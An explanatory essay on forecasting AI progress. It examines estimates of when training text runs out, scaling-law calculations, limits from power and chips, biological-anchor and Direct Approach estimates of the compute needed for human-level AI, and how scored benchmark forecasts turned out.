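Forecasters who argued from small exponents and compounding errors assumed that there would be enough training text. Others expected the text to run out first. According to DeepMind's Chinchilla results, ten times the compute calls for about three times as much text, and people do not write nearly fast enough to keep up. A forecaster can estimate the stock of usable text, extrapolate the growth of training sets, and find the year when training sets would be as large as the stock. This forecast combines a physical limit with a trend, so it fails if either one is wrong.

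### The 2022 forecast

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, made this calculation for text and images. The largest language dataset at the time held about 2 trillion words, and datasets had been doubling every 16 months. The total stock of text was at least 30 times larger, but developers preferred text that had passed some filter, such as peer review, Wikipedia's editors or the votes of Reddit users. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this high-quality stock held 9 trillion words (range 4.6 to 17 trillion) and was growing by 4 to 5% a year.

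They reached the 9 trillion by counting books, scientific papers and public computer code. For papers, they counted up to 170 million articles at 6,000 words each. They then scaled up the total, because these three sources made up 30 to 50% of the text in existing datasets and most of the rest came from the web. This assumed that developers would keep roughly the same mix.

The crossing date then follows from

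years left = ln(stock / largest dataset) / ln(yearly growth of datasets / yearly growth of stock)

If a stock of 9 trillion words of high-quality text grows by 4.5% a year and a training dataset of 2 trillion words grows by 69% a year, the dataset reaches the size of the stock in 3.1 years, at the end of 2025. The paper's own probabilistic model gave an earlier median of mid-2024, with exhaustion almost certain before 2027. For lower-quality text, the median was 2032 if datasets kept growing at their historical rate, and 2040 if the growth of compute limited them.

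The forecasters themselves inferred little from these dates, though few readers noticed. In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), a summary of the paper, they used a poll of colleagues to put the chance that a data shortage would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at only 20%. They expected developers to respond to a shortage by learning to use data better, which nobody had yet had much reason to do.

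### Why the date moved to 2028

Villalobos and colleagues revised the paper in 2024. Epoch AI's summary of the new version, *Will we run out of data?*, estimates the effective stock of public human text at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. Datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. The new median date for using up the stock was 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

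The old estimate was about 10 trillion tokens. One reason for the change was a 2023 finding that carefully filtered web text can train models better than curated collections. Web text no longer had to stay in proportion to books and papers, which multiplied the estimate by five. Another 2023 study found that models can read the same text several times with little loss of quality, which multiplied the estimate again by two to five.

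The estimate of the text stock, supposedly the physical half of the forecast, had therefore depended on how developers mixed their data. The text already existed, and better filters made it usable. The estimate was too low by a factor of 30, yet the date moved by only four years, because a quantity growing 2.4-fold a year grows 30-fold in just under four years. As long as the growth continues, crossing dates are fairly insensitive to errors in the stock.

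The new date also depended on overtraining, the common practice of training a model on more text than under the Chinchilla ratio. Epoch AI calculated that developers would use up the stock by 2027 if they overtrained by a factor of 5, and by 2025 if they overtrained by a factor of 100. Meta had overtrained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 by a factor of 10. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the forecasters, told Fortune (2024) that there was "a serious bottleneck here", since developers who run short of data cannot scale up their models efficiently.

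### Dynomight's calculation

In *First principles on AI scaling* (2023), the blogger dynomight used the Chinchilla formula to estimate how much limited data hurts a model, which a date for running out of text does not show. By this estimate, limited data accounted for more than 80% of the reducible loss (which the post calls the "error") in GPT-3, Gopher and Google's PaLM.

Dynomight used the faulty constants that DeepMind had published. The table shows the result recalculated with the constants from the later replication, and adds Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in 2024.

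| Model | Training tokens | Error, printed constants | Share due to limited data | Error, replication | Share due to limited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.3 trillion | 0.31 | 80% | 0.19 | 69% |
| PaLM | 0.78 trillion | 0.23 | 82% | 0.13 | 70% |
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 0.25 | 66% | 0.16 | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15 trillion | 0.13 | 65% | 0.08 | 42% |

The correction weakens the claim but leaves it standing for the older models. For Chinchilla the two parts become about equal.

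The blogger next asked how much more text developers could find. Datasets at the time held about a trillion tokens. Ten times more looked feasible, perhaps from Twitter or from a project to digitise every surviving book. Any further increase depended on how much of the web remained usable after filtering. With unlimited compute, training on 10 trillion tokens could reduce the error to 40% of its level at the time at best, and 500 trillion could reduce it to 13%. The tenfold increase came within about a year, when Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, but much of it came from the filtered web rather than the sources that had looked most promising.

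Renting enough hardware to train Chinchilla cost about $2.5 million. With the originally published exponents, halving the error takes 92 times the compute, so going from 0.24 to 0.12 would cost about $230 million. With the replication's exponents, the same reduction would cost about $120 million. Under the original exponents, an error of 0.01 would take roughly a billion times Chinchilla's compute and cost more than the world's yearly output.

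Llama 3.1 405B provides a rough check on the $230 million estimate. Its error is about half of Chinchilla's by either set of constants. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Meta trained the model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days, or 27.6 million chip-hours. At $2.50 to $3.00 an hour, that is $69 million to $83 million. The estimate was too high, mostly because chips had improved, but it was close enough to show that the next step was affordable. The check is limited because the errors in the table come from the formula, and nobody measured them on a common set of texts.

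The last part, converting error into ability, was the weakest. Dynomight drew a curve through three models' scores on BIG-Bench, a collection of language tasks, and used it to estimate that halving the error would bring a gain of around 17%. Dynomight warned in capital letters against trusting the curve. Later scores cannot show whether it was right, because developers also changed their data and added new kinds of training.

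### The reports of a slowdown

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, partly because good text was scarce. Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, thought the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. At a conference that December, Sutskever said, "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because "we have but one internet". Two months later, OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, which got the mixed reception that Coveney and Succi used as evidence.

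These reports relied largely on unnamed employees and described how useful the new models seemed, not whether their loss was higher than forecast. Even with unlimited text, a smaller increase in compute than the 70-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 should bring a smaller gain, so the disappointment does not by itself suggest a shortage of text.

The best-known rebuttal does not rule one out either. In November 2025 Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini project, wrote that the improvement from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was as big as any his team had seen, with "No walls in sight!" He was promoting his own product, and Google had not published the size of its training set. Tramel (2026), in *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, a lecture at Berkeley, compares the two quotations and mostly agrees with Vinyals, arguing that developers have changed what they train on.

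### Ways round the limit

The easiest response is to reuse the same text. The 2023 study of repetition found that this works well for about four passes in ordinary models. Tramel reports that mixture-of-experts models, which most leading developers now use, do worse after about two, because each expert network is trained on only a fraction of the text and memorises repeats more easily. Liu and Gore's theory would allow many more passes. Developers can also enlarge the model while keeping the dataset fixed. Epoch AI calculated from the Chinchilla formula that this could be equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before the gains levelled off.

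Synthetic data, which is text generated by one model to train another, offers a larger supply. Critics worried about "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose rare knowledge and become increasingly alike. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024, but in their experiments each generation's output replaced the previous data. When other researchers kept the human text and added synthetic text to it, the collapse did not occur.

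In early attempts, a strong model wrote textbooks from scratch. Microsoft's Phi models did well for their size with this method, but it produced only hundreds of billions of tokens and missed much of the web's variety. Rephrasing, in which a small model rewrites existing pages in other styles while keeping the facts, has scaled further. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. Tramel estimates that generating such text costs about 15% as much as training an 8-billion-parameter model on the whole dataset.

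Tramel cites a study of more than 1,000 models in which synthetic text alone did no better than ordinary web text, but a mixture with one third rephrased text reached the same loss five to ten times faster. Tramel works on synthetic data at Nvidia, which sells the chips that generate it, and calls such data "a multiplier on real data, not a replacement for it (yet)". Faster learning from a modest amount of text doesn't show that a model can keep learning after the text has run out, and a rephrased page contains no facts that the original lacked.

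Models can produce new information where a program can check the result. In programming and mathematics, a developer can generate many answers and keep those that pass a test or a proof checker. Epoch AI estimated that generating text good enough to train a model with ten times the generator's compute would take about as much compute as training the new model. That would double the total compute, a modest increase if it removed the limit on training text. But the estimate assumes that reasoning step by step improves the text as much as using a model ten times larger would. Nobody had shown that for pre-training at full scale.

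Images and video could in principle add about as much training data as the text of the indexed web. Epoch AI counted about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online, or roughly 400 trillion tokens at 22 tokens per image or second. It is unclear how much a model learns about language or reasoning from them. Private messages and closed social media could bring the total stock of text to 3,000 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues thought this would delay running out by only a year and a half, and that using the text would gravely violate people's privacy.

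The most important change by 2025 was the move towards reinforcement learning and inference compute. Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, anticipated the argument over it in a dialogue between a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic expects high-quality text to run out within a year. He calculates that developers have 100,000 times too little text, assuming that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ FLOP. He adds that nobody has shown that reinforcement learning can add abilities that pre-training did not supply. The believer answers that once a model solves a hard problem one time in a hundred, training can reward that success and make it more common.

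The believer's mechanism worked on mathematics and code, as the Olympiad results showed. The sceptic's arithmetic has held up better than his deadline. Even with Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens of available text, a Chinchilla-style run of 10³⁵ FLOP would need about 2,000 times as much text as exists. His other objection is also unresolved, since Tramel cites a 2025 finding that reinforcement learning mainly amplifies patterns already present after pre-training. If that finding is right, better text still raises what later stages of training can achieve.

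### Power, chips and latency

In August 2024, Epoch AI published a study of whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year through 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each resource would allow and found that text was unlikely to be the first limit.

| Resource | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
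| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Text, images, audio and video | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the delay as each batch of data passes through the model's layers in sequence. More chips can process a larger batch, but beyond a certain size, larger batches improve learning very little, so adding chips cannot shorten a training run indefinitely. Considering all the constraints together, Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be possible by 2030. It expected power to run short first, followed by chips.

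The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. The larger run would therefore need about 200 times as much power, or 6 gigawatts.

So far, power has held developers back less than the low end of the range implied. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that by the end of 2026 Anthropic will have about 3 GW of computing capacity and OpenAI about 4 GW. If either put 80% of that into one run, as Epoch AI assumed a company might, that run would already be within the range for 2030, though in practice both companies need much of their capacity to serve customers.

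The supply of chips looks tighter. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, it would grow 244-fold in six years, well short of 5,000-fold. Longer runs and lower precision could add another factor of six, but a single run would still need more than three times the share of the world's chips that Meta's used. That is possible for a company willing to pay, so the estimate for 2030 still holds, but with less margin than the range for chips suggests.

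### How close developers have come to the limit

Among models with published figures, training sets grew at about the expected rate of 2.4-fold a year until 2025. At that rate, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would grow to 36 trillion a year later, and in April 2025 Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and Meta about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. The same rate implies 86 trillion by the spring of 2026, but Tramel's February 2026 chart of open models stops at 40 trillion. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion, or more than 15 trillion as other models' tokenizers would count them. Motif 3 does not come from one of the largest companies, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their figures secret, so the apparent slowdown may not extend to the leading models.

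The 2022 limit was wrong, since 40 trillion tokens is about 32 trillion words, nearly twice the top of the range that Villalobos and colleagues gave for all high-quality text. The 2024 limit has probably not been reached, since 40 trillion is 13% of the new central estimate and well below its lower bound. Those 40 trillion tokens also include images and video, and Qwen 3's total includes synthetic text, so developers have used even less of the stock of human text than these totals. The scenario in which heavy overtraining exhausted the stock by 2025 did not happen, at least judging by what developers have made public.

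This is partly because developers turned to synthetic data and reinforcement learning while most of the estimated stock was still unused. They did so partly because these methods helped more with mathematics and code than additional web pages did. If they continue, training sets of human text may never grow as large as the stock, and the predicted date will pass without testing the estimate of 300 trillion tokens.

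## Estimates of the compute needed for human-level AI

Power, chips and text limit how much compute developers can use for a training run. Some forecasters have started from the other end. They estimate how much compute would be enough for an AI system to match a person, then ask when somebody could afford it. If the available compute grows at a steady rate, the date follows from the same kind of calculation as the date for running out of text:

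years to wait = log(compute needed / compute available) / log(yearly growth)

Suppose developers have a millionth of the compute they need, and the amount they can afford doubles every year. They will have to wait 20 years. If they turn out to need ten times as much as they thought, the wait grows by only 3.3 years. If their estimate is right but the amount they can afford doubles only every two years, the wait grows by 20 years.

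### Matching the speed of the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, as Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Moravec started with the retina, the part of the brain whose computations researchers understood best, and estimated that the whole brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. He then extended a graph of computer speeds and concluded that supercomputers would be that fast, and AI would match people, in about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

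According to Erdil, the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated in 1999 that the brain performs around 10¹⁶ operations a second. He combined this estimate with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict human-level AI in 2029.

Both speeds are now cheap to reach. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, each of its H100 chips performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 40 times Moravec's figure for a brain. Twenty-five such chips would match Kurzweil's figure and cost $60 to $75 an hour to rent. Kurzweil's date is still about three years away, so he may yet be right, but fast enough hardware has not been sufficient for human-level AI. Both men estimated the compute a brain uses while it works, which leaves out the compute needed to train a model.

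### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford to train a single transformative model with the methods of 2020. She released her 169-page report in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she called its numbers "very much in flux". *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022), a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicted that the report would affect millions of dollars of funding.

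Nobody knew how much compute a transformative model would take, so Cotra estimated it using several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The lifetime anchor, as Epoch AI explains in a summary of her report, is the number of operations a human brain performs from birth to age 32. Cotra first put this at about 10²⁷ FLOP, then raised it to 10²⁸, partly because human-made things tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. She gave this anchor little weight. It implied a substantial chance that the compute used for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, would already have been enough.

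The evolution anchor is the number of operations performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one did as much computing as a nematode, a tiny worm. These assumptions give a total of about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Her other anchors assume a neural network that runs at the speed of the brain. Its training compute is then

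training compute = operations per subjective second × subjective seconds of training

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For reading, that is three or four words. The length of training depends partly on the number of parameters, because larger networks need more examples. It also depends on what Cotra called the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts words gets feedback almost at once, but one that learns to run a company might not get feedback on a decision for months. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years, and divided this range into three anchors. In her last anchor, the network has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes and learns over long horizons.

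| Anchor | Median requirement, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (up to 17 minutes) | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (up to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (up to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of these were far too low.

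She then projected what developers could afford. She expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. The price of compute would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Forecasters often combine such trends into effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods. If a new method needs a third of the compute to reach the same ability, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with that method counts as 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

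Cotra estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

In August 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040 and gave a 15% chance by 2030. Her main reason was that her earlier forecast had required too capable a model. She had imagined one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but a model that automated most AI research might be enough, because it would speed up all later progress. Such a model could be smaller and learn over shorter horizons. She had also underestimated, by a factor of almost ten, how much compute a dollar bought in 2020. At the growth rates she had assumed, correcting that error alone moved the forecast about two and a half years earlier.

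### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that forecasters cannot predict when human-level AI will arrive by estimating the compute it needs, however careful they are. In his view, the date depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much compute a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the available compute, he argued, but they know almost nothing about the other two. He illustrated this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing the current minimum.

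He also argued that the brain's speed is weak evidence of how much compute an AI needs. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to run vast numbers of slow steps in parallel. A chip can perform a billion steps in sequence each second, which allows methods a brain cannot use. By his estimate, the brain's computation also uses about half a million times more energy than the physical minimum. He concluded that people who understood intelligence well enough could build a mind with less compute than a brain uses, but he gave no way to calculate how much less.

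Yudkowsky also pointed to Platt's law, a half-serious rule that AI forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away, as Cotra's median did.

One of Cotra's colleagues at Open Philanthropy replied that Yudkowsky had misread the report. Cotra argued that by the time developers could afford to reach transformative AI by training one enormous network with the methods of 2020, somebody would probably have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one. She therefore meant the estimate as a rough upper limit and did not assume that developers would use this method. The colleague also thought that Moravec deserved some credit, because if transformative AI arrives by the middle of this century, his 1988 forecast of 2010 will have been far more useful than the common view that nobody needed to think about it.

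The reply answers part of the objection, but it makes Cotra's median date of 2050 harder to justify. If the crude route only sets an upper limit, the most likely date should be earlier than the calculation gives. Cotra defended 2050 by noting that her model also left out obstacles, such as regulation and shortages of suitable data, which would make the date later. She did not calculate either adjustment, so her claim that they roughly cancel was a judgement.

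Yudkowsky also doubted the upper limit, because it holds only if the crude approach works at all. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT model, trained by the methods of the time, would stop improving at about the level one might expect of a GPT-4. That guess is hard to judge. GPT-4.5 disappointed many users, but developers soon began to get large gains from reinforcement learning and inference compute, so nobody has tested how far the older methods could have gone alone.

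### The parameter that went wrong

By February 2026, most forecasters in the field expected human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Alexander, who also wrote the 2022 review, asked in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) why Cotra's date looked about 20 years too late even though many of her assumptions had held up. Progress had come largely from more compute, as she had expected, and her estimates of spending and the price of compute had been close.

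Alexander relied on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, which compared Cotra's inputs with later measurements by Epoch AI. The assessment also covered Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research and gave a median of 2043. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Raw compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, partly because developers lengthened their training runs, which neither forecaster had considered. Better algorithms multiplied effective compute by another 3.0 a year, while the forecasts had assumed about 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, the error about algorithms accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between expected and actual growth.

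Cotra had taken her figure for algorithmic progress mainly from one study of image classifiers. The study measured how much compute six leading models from 2012 to 2019 needed, when retrained, to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The requirement halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years because researchers could work directly on that benchmark, whereas nobody can yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Later research found that the apparent pace of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, so it was a poor guide to the most advanced models. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this component, and the blogger Nostalgebraist had criticised her for basing it on so little evidence.

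The next table uses the waiting-time formula to show how much the wait depends on the growth rate. It starts from the 10²³ FLOP that Alexander gives for GPT-3 in 2020. The 2.5-fold rate combines the long-run assumptions in Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report, and is lower than the 3.6-fold rate in the retrospective.

| Anchor | Year reached at 2.5-fold growth | At 3.6-fold | At 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
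| Human lifetime | 2033 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2043 | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2045 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2055 | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2065 | 2052 | 2037 |

The medium-horizon row gives 2049 at the slowest growth rate, close to Cotra's median, and 2041 at the middle rate, close to Davidson's. At the measured rate it gives 2031, and Crox got 2030 by putting the measured rates into Davidson's full model. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a thousandfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by only three years, though critics had spent a great deal of effort on the anchors used to estimate it, especially the one about nematodes.

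These dates assume that growth continues unchanged, which becomes less plausible further down the table. The medium-horizon date of 2031 also leaves out Cotra's assumption that better algorithms could reduce the requirement by a factor of about 1,000 at most. At threefold a year, developers would have reached that limit by 2026. If the limit were real, the remaining progress would have to come from more compute, and the date would move to 2035.

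Alexander concluded that one wrong parameter can ruin a forecast that gets almost everything else right. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had identified a related fault in 2022. Cotra had used single values for how fast algorithms improve and prices fall, so her distribution did not reflect the uncertainty in those values. Using ranges would have put more probability on the early 2030s than the roughly 10% she gave them.

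Some less charitable readers suspected that about 2050 was the earliest date that would have sounded respectable in 2020, and that Cotra would have adjusted other inputs if a better estimate of algorithmic progress had produced an earlier one. Alexander thought this unlikely because Cotra had found only one suitable study to work from. Her 2022 revision does show that a reasonable person could change other inputs to the model.

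The retrospective also has a weakness, because it counts agreement with current opinion as success. Human-level AI has not arrived, so nobody knows whether 2030 is a better forecast than 2050. The measured growth in effective compute is solid evidence that Cotra's inputs were wrong, but it does not show that any of her anchors is right.

Progress since 2020 gives a little evidence about the anchors themselves. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year, it is about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2026 by 2020 standards. That is above the lifetime anchor, and no transformative model has appeared, but it is still almost 700 times below the short-horizon anchor. Alexander rejected short horizons because METR finds that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being transformative. But METR measures how long tasks take people, while Cotra's horizon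 describes how quickly a model gets feedback in training. Developers still do much of their training on next-token prediction, which has a horizon of about a second, yet the resulting models can complete tasks that take people hours or days. If anything, this makes the short-horizon anchor more plausible than Cotra thought.

### Using a scaling law instead of the brain

In 2023 Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, which estimates the compute requirement without using the brain. It assumes that if nobody can distinguish an AI's work from a person's, the AI is as good at that work as the person. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the idea with a game. A judge studies samples from a human and an AI, then receives new work from one of them and has to say whose it is. The more of this work the judge needs to see to be 90% sure, the better the AI. Chess games rarely last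 more than 100 moves, so if a grandmaster would need 250 moves to recognise the AI, its play is indistinguishable from a grandmaster's in practice.

For text, a scaling law can predict how long the judge will need. An ideal judge compares how probable each token is in human writing with how probable it is under the model. If the irreducible loss equals the true unpredictability of human text, each human token provides, on average, an amount of evidence equal to the model's reducible loss. A judge who starts at even odds is 90% sure when the odds reach nine to one. In its simplest form, the formula is

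tokens needed = slowdown × ln 9 / reducible loss

where ln 9 is about 2.2. The slowdown allows for the fact that real judges use evidence less well than ideal ones. With the constants from the Chinchilla replication, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.16, so an ideal judge would need about 14 tokens to recognise its writing. A judge with a slowdown of 10 would need 140.

Epoch AI applied this method to scientific papers because it thought automating science was the most likely way for software to transform the world. Suppose a paper has 10,000 tokens and the slowdown is 10, meaning that a human judge needs 10 times as much text as an ideal judge to tell the model's writing from a person's. To pass as human for a whole paper, the model needs a reducible loss of 0.0022. With the constants DeepMind published for Chinchilla, training such a model takes at least about 10³⁷ FLOP. With the replication's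 constants, it takes 1.5 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about 750 times less, because loss falls faster with compute. Convergence Analysis reports that the correction also moves the dates in Epoch AI's own model earlier.

The original Chinchilla result had instead raised Cotra's compute estimate, because she fixed the size of the network by comparison with the brain, and the result showed that a network of a given size needs more text. The Direct Approach fixes the loss, so the same finding can lower its estimate by showing a more efficient way to reach that loss.

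Epoch AI meant its figure as an upper bound. An AI might do useful science long before it could imitate a scientist perfectly. For example, the systems that won Olympiad gold in 2025 had to write correct proofs, but a judge didn't have to mistake those proofs for a student's. AI might also transform the world through something other than science.

The bound has weaknesses. A model could pass the test without being able to do the science, by writing a paper with invented measurements that a judge who sees only the text could not tell from real ones. The calculation also extends the Chinchilla formula more than ten orders of magnitude beyond the runs used to fit it. In the example with the replication's constants, the model would need 1.6 × 10¹⁷ tokens of text, about 500 times Epoch AI's later estimate of all public human text.

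The result also depends heavily on the slowdown, which reflects how carefully the hypothetical judge reads and which nobody had measured. Epoch AI described an experiment that could measure it and meanwhile let users enter their own estimates. In the example, raising the slowdown from 10 to 100 allows ten times as much reducible loss and cuts the compute by a factor of about 400,000, to 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's separate study of power and chips suggests that developers could use that much compute before 2030, whereas the amount needed at a slowdown of 10 is well beyond any planned computer.

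Epoch AI expressed this uncertainty as a probability distribution and lowered the probability of small compute requirements, because training runs of up to 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI. It then added projections of spending, hardware and algorithmic progress. Its starting estimate for algorithmic progress was a 2.5-fold gain a year. This figure also came from computer vision, but it was much closer than Cotra's to the threefold rate found later. The forecast gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. Transformative AI did not arrive by 2025, which is weak evidence against the forecast because it had considered arrival by then unlikely.

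### Searching for the right algorithm

Erdil used the brain again in March 2025, this time to estimate how hard it is to discover a good learning algorithm. A brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over the first 30 years of life. A person learns from the data of one lifetime. Erdil inferred from the size of the genome that the brain's learning algorithm takes up much less than 100 megabytes. Evolution found this algorithm with far less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP of useful computation, a limit that follows from thermodynamics. Erdil concluded that these resources must be enough to match a person at any mental task.

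Developers already had the necessary speed, training compute and, for most tasks, data. Leading models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute about two years earlier. Because these models were still worse than people at many things, he inferred that developers lacked the right algorithm. The remaining question was how much compute they would need to find it.

Erdil assumed that the compute needed for human-level AI was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between what developers had already used and 10⁴⁵ FLOP. He estimated that all past projects together had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP, and he expected this total to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade. Starting from 10³⁰, developers would cross 3 of the 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a probability of 20%. Starting from 10²⁶, they would cross 3 of 19, or about 16%. Erdil halved the 20% to allow for errors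 in the model, which left a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thought the true probability was significantly higher, because developers could make up for a worse algorithm by using more compute for training and inference.

The arithmetic is simple enough to show how much depends on the starting assumptions. The table gives the probability before any halving.

| Spent so far, in FLOP | Most the search could take | Growth by 2030 | Chance of success |
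|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10⁴⁵ | 1,000-fold | 20% |
| 10²⁶ | 10⁴⁵ | 1,000-fold | 16% |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁴⁵ | 100-fold | 13% |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁴¹, Cotra's evolution anchor | 1,000-fold | 27% |
| 10³⁰ | 10³⁵ | 1,000-fold | 60% |

The fifth row might suit someone who thinks researchers search far more efficiently than evolution did. Evolution relies on random changes and selection, whereas researchers can work out why a method failed. The biology doesn't determine how much this helps.

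The logarithmic scale affects the forecast even more. If every FLOP between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵ were equally likely to be the one that completed the search, the chance of finishing by 2030 would be about one in a trillion. A logarithmic scale is sensible when even the order of magnitude is unknown, but the choice reflects that ignorance rather than a measurement. The brain provides only the upper end of the range, and the forecast for 2030 depends mostly on how the probability is spread below it.

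The estimate should also change as time passes. If spending grows steadily, developers will have crossed roughly one of the three orders of magnitude by late 2026. AI systems have improved a great deal since Erdil wrote, but they still do worse than people on work that requires judgement, so by his standard the search is not over. An observer who started with his 20% should now give about 2/14, or 14%, to success by 2030. This calculation considers only whether AI systems have fully matched people, so it cannot account for the past year's progress, which many observers would see as a sign that the search is close to its end.

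Newer forecasts therefore base the target on the performance of AI systems. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replaced the biological anchors with METR's time horizons. Its model estimates how much effective compute it would take to produce an "automated coder", a system so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In a 2026 update, the group moved its forecast dates slightly earlier.

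The choice of target now matters less than it did for Cotra. According to Alexander, the group guessed that AI would start to seriously speed up its own development at a horizon between a few weeks and a few months. If the horizon is already one working week and doubles every 3.6 months, as press reports of METR's latest results suggest, it will reach one month in about seven months and three months in a little over a year. But Alexander warned that a horizon of a few months in real work might be a very different number on METR's chart, and nobody has measured how to convert one to the other.

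## How scored forecasts have turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast of human-level AI, but since 2021 several groups have asked people to forecast nearer events, mostly benchmark scores, and compared the forecasts with the results. The forecasters usually underestimated AI's progress on tests, although some more recent forecasts were too high.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a contest to forecast the best AI scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. The benchmarks were MMLU, a set of school mathematics competition problems called MATH, and two tests of whether models could recognise actions in videos and classify images altered to fool them.

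The best MATH score when the forecasts were made was 6.9%. The forecasters' central estimate was 12.7% for June 2022 and a little over 50% for 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that a new model scored 50.3% on the day the first forecasts fell due. On MMLU, the forecasters predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far into the tails of their probability distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than predicted on videos, but slower on altered images.

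The forecasters could combine past trends, base rates and expert opinion as they liked. For MATH they had almost no trend to extend, because researchers had tested only a few models on it. One commenter suggested looking at how scores on other new benchmarks had changed in their first year. On LAMBADA, a test of language understanding, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That comparison would have made 50% on MATH look much less surprising, but the commenter proposed it only after seeing the result.

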